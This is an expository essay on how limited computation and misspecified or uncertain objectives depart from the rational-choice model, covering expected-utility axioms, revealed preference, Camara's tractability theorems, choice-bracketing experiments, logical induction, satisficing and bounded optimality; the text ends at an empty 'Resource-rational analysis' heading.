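# Limited computation and wrong objectives as departures from the rational-choice model

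## What does the rational-choice model assume?

The rational-choice model describes an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) as choosing, from its options and given its beliefs, whatever maximises its expected utility. Economists use it to predict what consumers will buy and to judge whether a new tax leaves them better off. Many philosophers treat it as a standard that choices ought to meet, and engineers build programs that maximise a numerical score. In all these uses, the agent knows what it wants and picks the best available option. A real agent may lack the time, memory or information to find the best option, and it may pursue the wrong objective or one it is unsure of.

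### Options, beliefs and utilities

The model has few parts. The agent has a set of options. Each option leads to some outcome, often depending on facts the agent does not know, and the agent's beliefs attach a probability to each possibility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

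EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. Suppose a large omelette is worth 10 to the cook, a small one 8 and a ruined one 0. If the cook thinks the egg is 90% likely to be fresh, adding it has an expected utility of 9, which is better than the certain 8 from leaving it out. At 70%, the expected utility falls to 7, so the cook should leave it out. The choice changes because the cook's beliefs change, while the utilities stay the same. The formula does not restrict what the cook may care about. An outcome includes every fact that matters to the person choosing, so the model fits a generous cook as well as a greedy one.

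### What the axioms establish

Few people could list their utilities if asked, so the numbers have to come from somewhere. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived them from preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. They needed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
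- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries as if it were computing their expected utilities from some utility function. Theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Continuity makes the utilities measurable, because it guarantees that the agent is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some lottery over the best and worst outcomes. If the ruined omelette has a utility of 0 and the large one has a utility of 1, and the cook is indifferent between a small omelette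 for certain and an 80% chance of the large one (with a 20% chance of ruin), then the small omelette has a utility of 0.8.

The zero and unit of that scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice, so the numbers 10, 8 and 0 describe the same cook as 1, 0.8 and 0. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the method to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, by deriving the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities from its choices.

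Theorists disagree about what the derived numbers measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing down preferences. If utility is only shorthand for what an agent chooses, an agent that chooses consistently cannot pursue the wrong objective, because its objective is whatever its choices maximise. Calling an objective wrong therefore requires a standard outside the agent's choices. The theorems leave room for such a standard. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent might satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual beliefs and desires differ from the derived ones, although the same note regards a match as the best explanation.

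### Revealed preference

Economists mostly observe purchases, and a corresponding theorem applies to those. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first. For example, a shopper buys four apples and two loaves for $10 in a week when apples cost $2 and loaves $1, although two apples and four loaves would have cost $8. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves, although the earlier basket would have cost $8. The shopper has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, so no utility function that rises with the quantity of goods can fit both weeks.

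The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such a model of shopping rules out only cycles of this sort. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the result as follows: a record of purchases without such cycles always fits some continuous, strictly increasing utility function. The requirement that more goods bring more utility is essential because, without some restriction, every record would fit the model, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

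Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. The score is the largest fraction to which the budgets in the comparison can be scaled without leaving a contradiction. The shopper above scores 0.8, since each rejected basket cost $8 out of $10. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on such budget problems. It scored better than human subjects in comparable tests, but had only two goods to choose between. A high score is no evidence of a good objective. Andrews stresses that an agent can satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function, and that many utility functions fit the same finite record.

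*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes the extreme case of a person who has a clear sense of what would make them happy but, because of some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that brings the least happiness. The person's choices are perfectly consistent, but an economist who inferred preferences from them would get those preferences exactly backwards.

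Consistent choices also reveal little about how the agent made them. Rubinstein and Salant consider satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955, where an agent goes through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough. The agent doesn't search for a maximum, but if an observer ignores the order and notes only which options the agent sometimes picks, the choices fit a maximiser with two levels of utility, one for satisfactory options and one for the rest. *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011) gives a general proof that limits on computation have no observable consequences in consumer choice. Some utility functions are very hard to maximise, but the model requires only that purchases look as if the shopper had maximised some utility function, which can be easier. The theorems therefore show only that a consistent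 agent acts as if it maximised utility, and the agent may have computed expected utilities, followed a habit or copied a neighbour.

### Choices that follow one another

Many decisions come in sequences, where each choice affects the next. The standard description of such a sequence is a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces its main ingredients through both economics and machine learning. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. Each action brings an immediate reward, given by a reward function, and moves the agent to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

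Think of a car owner who decides every year whether to keep the car or replace it. The state is the car's age and condition. Keeping an old car saves money this year and makes an expensive breakdown more likely later, so the reward for this year alone is a poor guide. The rational owner follows the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The mathematician Richard Bellman expressed the solution as an equation in which the value of a state refers to the values of the states that may follow:

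V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × the expected V(next state)

Here r is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. In general, one action is best in each state, so an owner who follows the best policy does the same thing whenever a state recurs. Recorded behaviour is much less regular.

### Where a choice can go wrong

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) divides a decision into parts that can fail separately. The agent has a set of options X. A function F gives the probabilities of each option's consequences, and u is the agent's true objective. The best choice is the option in X whose consequences, according to F, score highest on u.

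The agent may misunderstand the problem, believing that its options are Z instead of X, perhaps because it has overlooked some, or that their consequences follow G instead of F. Bernheim and colleagues call this characterisation failure. In a judgment failure, the agent understands the problem but pursues objective v instead of u. In an optimisation failure, the agent knows its options and their consequences and has the right objective, but still doesn't find or choose the maximum.

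Limited computation mainly causes optimisation failures, in which the agent runs out of time or patience before reaching the best available option. It can also cause characterisation failures, in which the agent misunderstands the problem, because people save effort by using a simplified picture of what their actions will do. The two kinds of failure are not sharply separated. For example, never noticing an option is a characterisation failure, while noticing it but skipping it to save effort is an optimisation failure, but the resulting choices look the same.

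A misspecified objective counts as a judgment failure, and Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a case in a human being. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight. One can show that drinkers forget about health or hold false beliefs about the risks, but those are misunderstandings of the consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact shows that the judgment is wrong. The objection is weaker when one party writes the objective and another carries it out. Rawat and Rust note that it is often unclear what reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. If the robot maximises the reward as written and the table is still dirty, the written reward v is wrong because it does not match u, the objective the designer intended.

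The framework also calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect optimisation, would change it. This covers more than mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues do not count a shortcut as a mistake if the effort it saves outweighs the worse results, but someone better at calculating could still improve on the choice. An agent can also reason badly and pick the best option by luck, in which case the choice is not improvable.

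The word "misspecification" covers several different problems. For example, a navigation app that minimises travel time when its user wants a safe route has a misspecified objective, and better computation will only help it find fast, dangerous roads more efficiently. Now suppose the app has no information on whether its user prefers speed or safety. Its objective is then uncertain but not necessarily wrong. It can assign a probability to each preference and choose a route that does reasonably well on both, or ask the user. People can also be uncertain about their objectives. When Bernheim and colleagues asked subjects why they lacked confidence in a choice, one reason was doubt about which considerations ought to count.

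The remaining problem is that an observer may have a misspecified behavioural model, a wrong assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. An analyst who studies the user's past trips may conclude that the user prefers motorways, when in fact the user has never heard of the side roads. Rubinstein and Salant give a simpler example, in which a manager with two candidates' files takes the one on top of the pile without reading either, and an observer infers that the manager thinks this candidate is better. One of these problems can also cause another. If the app learns its objective from past trips and makes the same assumption as the analyst, it will learn the wrong objective.

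### One record, several explanations

Suppose a person faces the same two options many times. One is worth 10 to her and the other 8, and she takes the better one 70% of the time. When utilities are fixed and one option is clearly best, the rational-choice model predicts that she will take it every time. Such inconsistency is common. Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* reports that when experimenters repeat a question, a substantial fraction of people's choices reverse, whether the trials are minutes or days apart.

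The usual way to describe her behaviour is softmax choice, which economists call logit and computer scientists often call Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). For two options A and B,

P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

The parameter β measures how sensitive the choices are to value. At β = 0 she chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the better one. The formula is equivalent to saying that the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value, a form that *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) also gives. The odds here are 0.7 to 0.3, whose logarithm is about 0.85, and the difference is 2, so β is about 0.42. This value depends on the utility scale. Utilities of 20 and 16 would describe the same preferences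 but give a β of about 0.21.

Softmax fits the 70% but does not explain it. One possible explanation is that her tastes change, and on three days in ten she really does prefer the other option. Rawat and Rust show that choices obey the softmax formula exactly if each option's value receives a random addition that only the chooser can see, and these additions follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution). A person like this always picks the option she values most at that moment. If the record pools many people, the 70% could arise without anyone's tastes changing. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, observe that in studies of demand the 70% would normally stand for the share of consumers who prefer the first option, whereas psychologists would read it as variability within one person.

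She may also stop comparing the options before she is sure which is better, because thinking takes effort. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this too can lead to the softmax formula. Or her hand may slip, which economists call a tremble, and some statistical models of choice include a separate probability for it. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature, including that people consider only some of the options or randomise on purpose.

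The explanations differ in how much she loses by choosing the other option 30% of the time. If her tastes change, she loses nothing, because that option was the better one on those days. If her hand slips, she loses 2 on three occasions in ten, or 0.6 per choice on average. If thinking takes effort, she loses the same 0.6 but saves some effort, which may be worth the loss. The explanations also predict different behavior if the worse option's value falls from 8 to 6. Softmax with the same β then has her choosing the better option about 84% of the time, while a hand that slips regardless of the stakes leaves her at 70%. Under certain conditions, researchers can also use response times to separate preference from noise when choices alone are not enough.

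None of this establishes whether her departures from the best choice have a direction. A bias is a departure that has the same direction on average, while a random error varies from one occasion to the next and averages out to zero. If the best plan is to save $500 a month, someone who saves about $400 every month has a bias, and someone who saves anything from $300 to $700, with an average of $500, makes random errors. The distinction is easier to miss when there are only two options, because every wrong choice loses value even when the misjudgments behind it average out to zero. Suppose the person with the 70% record always takes the better option when it is listed first, but takes it only 40% of the time when it is listed second. If each order is equally common, the average is 70% and β is still 0.42. An observer who relied on that β would wrongly predict 70% for both orders.

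## Can an agent compute the choices the model requires?

Most plans combine many decisions, and the number of possible plans grows far faster than the number of decisions. A couple renovating a house might face 50 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the kitchen or replace the boiler. If no decision affected another, they could make each one separately, with 50 comparisons in all. But moving the kitchen changes where the pipes go, and every item draws on the same savings, so the couple has to compare whole plans. There are 2⁵⁰ of these, or about 10¹⁵. A computer checking a million plans a second would need about 36 years to check them all, and each extra decision would double the time.

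### What makes a problem hard

A problem with many options can still be easy to solve. A road map contains an astronomical number of routes between two cities, yet a phone quickly finds the shortest one because its method rules out most routes without checking them. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem's description. Trying every plan takes about 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows any polynomial.

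NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and packing problems. The conjecture that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method is called P ≠ NP. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it, and his results assume either this conjecture or a stronger one.

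According to Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, ordinary shopping is NP-hard when goods come in whole units. They doubt that a person could solve the problem optimally, and suggest that households may copy one another or keep separate mental budgets for different kinds of spending.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best choice for every shopping list, however long. Most cases may still be easy to solve, and it may be easy to find an answer close to the best. Someone with $20 and five things on the list, for example, easily solves a case of an NP-hard problem. The result also does not apply to any single menu because, as Camara points out, an agent could have memorised the right answer to that one.

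### How often the problem is hard

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that maximising subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations. Their main target is Savage's assumption that the agent can rank all its options. A shopper choosing from 10 goods can form 1,024 different bundles. Bossaerts and colleagues put the number of comparisons at up to 102 million, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed, and 1,024 bundles make only 523,776 pairs. The error barely affects the argument, because a typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 items and each item doubles the number of bundles. A more serious weakness is that a large number of bundles doesn't prove intractability. The NP-hardness results do prove it for particular problems, but the claim about "most situations" still depends on a judgment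 about which problems people meet.

There is some evidence that complexity theory applies to people as well as computers. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of research and reports that human effort and performance seem to follow the difficulty that the theory assigns to different cases of a problem. However, people do not appear to decide in advance how much effort a hard case deserves.

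Making decisions in sequence adds to the computation. Bellman's equation, which gives the car owner's best replacement policy, requires a value for every state. With 10 grades of age and 10 grades of condition, one car has 100 states. If a firm has ten cars and one mechanic, the best time to replace one car depends on the states of the others, so the firm has to consider all ten together, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Solving the equation takes time that is polynomial in the number of states, so the obstacle is the number of states. If every car had its own mechanic and its own budget, the firm could solve ten small problems separately.

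Bossaerts and colleagues reject economists' standard defence that people need only choose as if they had done the calculations. They argue that if someone's choices match the solutions of an intractable problem, then that person has solved it, so the problem was not intractable.

### What a finite record can hide

The reply of Bossaerts and colleagues works only if the choices match in every case, and no observer sees every case. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, the economist Federico Echenique and the computer scientists Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved that an observer's record of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it fits one that is easy to maximise. *Complexity and economics* (2011) adds that this function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including those the shopper never faced. So if a shopper's last 200 trips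 fit a utility function that is very hard to maximise, they also fit one that is easy to maximise.

The result applies only to trips that have already happened. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, note that methods for constructing a utility function from purchases typically produce one about as long as the purchase record, and that such a function tends to overfit. If the shopper decides by an intractable utility function, the easy function must mispredict some purchase after trip 200. Otherwise it would provide a fast way of maximising the intractable one, which is a contradiction.

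The as-if defence thus works as a description of what a shopper has bought, but not as a claim that the shopper would choose correctly from any budget. Economists need something like that stronger claim to predict the effects of a new tax. Prediction becomes feasible once the analyst restricts the utility function. For example, Zadimoghaddam and Roth give an efficient method for the case where the values of different goods add up, and the amount of data it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

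### Camara's theorems

Camara considers an agent whose choices must fit the rational-choice model on every menu. Each option is a lottery with n components, such as the incomes from n investments. On the important menus, the agent picks each component from a separate short list. If every list has k entries, the length of the menu's description grows in proportion to n, but the number of combinations is kⁿ.

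Camara then imposes two conditions. First, the choices must maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. Second, a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer, must be able to produce the choices from the description of any menu in polynomial time. This second condition, the tractability axiom, is weak, because a method can run in polynomial time and still be far too slow for a person. The menus also include every choice between two lotteries. These choices determine the agent's utility function (apart from its zero and unit), so an analyst can't replace a hard function with an easy one as Echenique, Golovin and Wierman did.

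Now suppose that the components are interchangeable, as a dollar from one investment is with a dollar from another. Camara's first theorem is that, if P ≠ NP, the agent's utility function must be a sum with one term per component:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

An agent with this utility function can choose each component without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. But the function is severely restrictive. An investor who cares only about total income can have such a function only if they are indifferent to risk, because a curved function of a total can't be written as a sum of separate functions of its components.

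The proof converts logic puzzles into menus. In the puzzle called MAX 2-SAT, the solver receives a list of statements and has to label each letter true or false so that as many statements as possible hold. For example:

- A or B
- not-A or C
- not-B or not-C

The puzzle becomes a menu if the agent must choose between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery for each letter. A random draw selects one of the statements, and a lottery pays 1 if its label makes that statement hold and 0 otherwise. If the agent's utility is the largest single payment it receives, its expected utility is the share of statements that hold. Labelling A and C true and B false satisfies all three statements and gives an expected utility of 1, whereas labelling everything true gives 2/3. An agent that chose optimally from every such menu would solve every such puzzle, and the puzzle is NP-hard. Camara devotes most of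 the work to showing that a similar conversion exists for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum.

The utility function in this example is plausible for a person who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She chooses whether an apple arrives when a coin lands heads or when it lands tails, and chooses separately for an orange on the same coin flip. She should put one on heads and the other on tails, so that she always eats. A narrow bracketer notices only that each fruit has a 50% chance of arriving either way, so she may put both on heads and go hungry half the time.

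If the components are not interchangeable, the agent can tractably maximise a wider range of utility functions. Camara's example is a consumer choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat. The consumer can work out the best purchases for each location separately and then compare locations. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and proves, under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that every tractable agent who maximises expected utility behaves this way. The utility functions that allow it can be described using a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two that interact. The lines must be sparse, in a sense Camara makes precise and calls Hadwiger separability.

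Many objectives do not satisfy this condition, and an agent with one of them cannot maximise it exactly. It can still obey the axioms by maximising a simpler function, but it may then do much worse by its true objective. Suppose an agent's true objective is the square root of its total winnings, and it makes 98 choices between two kinds of lottery. A "bunched" lottery pays 1 with probability 2%, and all the bunched lotteries pay on the same occasion. A "spread" lottery pays 1 with probability 1%, and each pays on a different occasion. A bracketer compares 2% with 1% and takes the bunched lottery every time. This gives it a 2% chance of winning 98, which is worth about 0.20 under the true objective. Taking the spread lottery every time would give it a 98% chance of winning 1, which is worth 0.98.

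With more choices of this kind, the bracketer's share of the best possible value falls towards zero. Camara proves, assuming a conjecture of intermediate strength, that for many objectives, including this one, the same is true of every tractable agent that obeys the expected-utility axioms. A simple greedy rule avoids this problem. The agent takes the choices in order and picks whatever adds most to its objective given its earlier choices, ignoring later ones. In the example, it takes one bunched lottery and then 97 spread ones, for a value of 0.99. The rule guarantees at least half the best possible value whenever extra winnings never lower the objective and have diminishing returns. But it breaks the continuity axiom, because earlier choices take absolute priority over later ones. An agent could also run both the bracketing method and the greedy rule on each menu and keep the better result.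 It would never do worse than the bracketer, but it would also break the axioms.

So if an agent violates the axioms, it doesn't follow that it would have done better by obeying them. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the violations people actually commit are useful in this way.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers two common objections. The first is that people are not Turing machines. Camara replies that the argument assumes only that people can't efficiently solve problems that computers can't solve efficiently. The second objection is to worst-case analysis. If a method takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest, a sensible person would run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, pick something reasonable. Camara agrees, but notes that such a person does not maximise expected utility in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. This is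 a fair answer, but it narrows what the theorems establish. They rule out conforming on every menu, but a person might still conform on nearly every menu they face.

### Bracketing in the laboratory

People do bracket their choices, considering each one separately, even when the calculation is easy. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss, which gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain with the sure loss gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

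This shows that most subjects failed to combine the choices, but it doesn't show that they treated each one in isolation. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that could refute either account. About 300 students at two Canadian laboratories took part in one of three experiments, in which they invested in risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or shopped for imaginary apples and oranges. Each student made five decisions on paper. Some decisions had two parts, on separate pages, and the payment depended on the sum of the two. Some parts reappeared elsewhere, alone or paired with a different part. A narrow bracketer, whatever their tastes, should make the same choice in a part wherever it appears, while a broad bracketer should respond to the total.

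One investment decision had two parts. In the first, students divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token if a die landed on 1–3 and another that paid $1.20 per token if it landed on 4–6. In the second, they divided 16 tokens between two assets that each paid $1 per token on the same rolls. Someone who dislikes risk should put all 10 tokens in the first part on 4–6 and 14 of the 16 in the second part on 1–3, which yields $14 whatever the roll. The most common response was to put 4 tokens on 1–3 in the first part and split the second part evenly. That yields either $12 or $15.20, which is riskier and averages only $13.60. Only one of the 99 students came close to the certain $14.

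Across the three experiments, 40–43% of the students made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how much behaviour each account permits, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of the students, broad bracketing 13% and something in between 6%. In the shopping experiment, where the experimenters set the value of every bundle, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less from the two-part decisions than broad bracketers did.

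Bracketing can also mislead an observer about what people want. In one part of the experiment with strangers, students divided $16 into $6.80 and $9.20 on average, as if many cared little about equality. Ellis and Freeman found that the narrow bracketers split the $16 almost evenly. The broad bracketers all gave $14 to one person and $2 to the other, because they had given the second person $12 in the other part.

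These findings fit Camara's prediction about behaviour better than his explanation of it. The investment decision above has only 187 possible combinations, too few for intractability to explain why people miss the best one. Perhaps people learn to bracket narrowly in larger problems, where they need to, and carry the habit into small ones, but the experiments don't test that. Inattention explains only some of the narrow bracketing. In online follow-ups, a prompt to examine both parts led more people to look at both but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to combine the parts but did not.

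### Bets on the digits of π

Finding the best option given its beliefs is hard for the agent, and the model also requires a lot of the beliefs themselves. A rational agent's probabilities must respect logic, so it has to give probability 1 to anything that follows from what it already knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Bossaerts and colleagues mention one form of this assumption, in which Savage's agent must divide the possibilities into mutually exclusive states. Doing so may take a great deal of logical work.

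Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. The definition of π determines that digit, so a logically omniscient agent values the ticket at either $10 or nothing. Anyone else would sensibly treat the ten digits as equally likely and pay up to about $1, but those beliefs are incoherent by the model's standards.

Savage raised this case himself in a 1967 paper, *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*. To comply with his theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. A person can know one fact, know that it implies another, and still not know the second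 because they haven't drawn the inference. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view, a bettor who hasn't computed the digit may reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being 7. Hacking's standard allows for the bettor's ignorance, but it gives little guidance on which probabilities are good ones before the calculation is done.

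Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for the probabilities an agent assigns to mathematical statements in *Logical Induction* (2016). The agent's probabilities are prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day the agent updates its prices while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The agent counts as a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The traditional standard of coherence is much stricter, because it rules out any prices that a trader with unlimited computing power could exploit.

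Meeting this standard guarantees that the probabilities settle down over time and become logically consistent in the limit. If some fast program can list a series of provable statements, the agent learns to give them probabilities close to 1, even when the proofs take far longer to find. If no fast method can predict a sequence of remote digits of π, the probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%, the common-sense answer for the ticket. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern the long run and put no useful limit on how bad the probabilities may be on a given day.

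A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It has access to hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must also keep testing it, and may dismiss it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises.

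Suppose a hypothesis recommends buying the π tickets at $2 each and predicts a profit. The agent buys some, finds that about one in ten wins, and stops trusting the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to value lotteries of this kind at their average reward, whether the outcomes are truly random or merely too hard to predict. If a fast method for predicting the digits existed, the agent would eventually profit from it. As with logical induction, the agent needs many similar decisions to learn from, and the theory guarantees nothing about the first ticket or a one-time choice. Bounded optimality, which evaluates an agent's program by how well it performs on the agent's own hardware, does not require an endless series of decisions.

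## What is rational for an agent that cannot compute everything?

An agent that cannot find the best option still has to choose, and some ways of choosing are better than others. The proposed standards of rationality for such an agent differ mainly in what they evaluate. Some apply to a single choice and the thinking behind it, while others apply to the program or mental habit that produces many choices.

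### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed satisficing as a form of rational choice for agents with limited knowledge and computing ability. A satisficing agent searches until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, then takes it. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. A satisficing seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000 without working out whether a better one might follow.

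The result depends on the aspiration level. Simon showed that the best aspiration level for any day equals the price the seller can expect if the house does not sell that day. Suppose the seller has three days, and each day's offer is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day the seller has to accept any offer, and the average offer is $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore accept only $15,000 or more. With this rule, the expected price if the house does not sell on the first day is about $16,667, so on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000.

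This calculation requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's seller doesn't know these probabilities, so they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. More generally, people's aspirations rise when they easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't, so the search eventually ends. Accepting a satisfactory option can also save a lot of work. Simon tried this on two chess positions, where the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways. He looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one and had to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences.

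A seller who knew the cost of waiting and searching could calculate how long to hold out. Simon acknowledged this, but his central argument was that people generally do not know these costs. His proposal therefore describes a workable procedure without establishing how good it is, since an agent with low aspirations can satisfice and still do badly.

### When to stop thinking

Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, takes into account the time and other resources that computation uses. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Such an agent computes further only while the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the utility lost by the extra computation.

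For example, a traveller knows that route A takes 50 minutes. Route B has complicated connections, and she thinks it is equally likely to take 40 minutes or 64. That averages 52, so without further thought she would take A. She has the timetable and could work out B's true time in 3 minutes. Half the time she would find that B saves 10 minutes, and otherwise she would take A as planned. The calculation saves 5 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 3 minutes but not if it takes 6. It has value only because it might change her choice. If B could take anywhere from 52 to 64 minutes, working out the exact figure would be pointless, because she would take A regardless.

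Looking only one calculation ahead can make her stop too early. Suppose route C takes 30 minutes if two connections both work and 70 otherwise. She gives each connection an independent 50% chance of working, and checking one takes 2 minutes. Checking only one can't improve her choice, because even if it works, C's average only falls to 50 minutes, the same as A's. But checking both gives her a one in four chance of saving 20 minutes, which saves 5 minutes on average and takes at most 4.

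To choose its calculations well, an agent has to plan a whole sequence of them. This is a new decision problem, and according to Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), it is often harder than the original one. An agent with several problems to solve must also consider what else it could do with the time. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tests language models on this by giving them several problems and one shared budget of computation. The models struggled to divide the budget sensibly, and sometimes failed a problem because they had used up the budget on others. The benchmark also measures how much output goes into problems that the model gets wrong.

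### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid planning every deliberation by evaluating the agent's whole program. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, L. It will face environments from a set E, some more probable than others. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in those environments. The time the program spends thinking affects V because the world keeps changing while it thinks.

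The best program a computer can run is not necessarily one that always takes the best action. In tournament chess, a perfectly rational player would always make the best move without running out of time, which no real program can do. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score. That program will sometimes make bad moves. These moves don't count against its rationality if every program that avoids them does worse over all its games.

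Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that has three procedures for the same task. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. When a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure.

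Now suppose the deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes before the deadline 30% of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time, for 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also scores 0.25, and no program scores higher. The 7-second procedure is therefore a poor choice for this machine, even though it gives the best answers.

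Sequences do better when there are more procedures to choose from. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must sort or reject each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. With a sequence, a quick, rough reading was already available whenever the next letter came early.

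Some program always meets this standard, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian could prove optimality only for very simple agents, and could not yet identify, for example, the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They also defined a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. In the example with three procedures, a designer who doesn't know the deadlines can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds one after another. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines.

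### Resource-rational analysis

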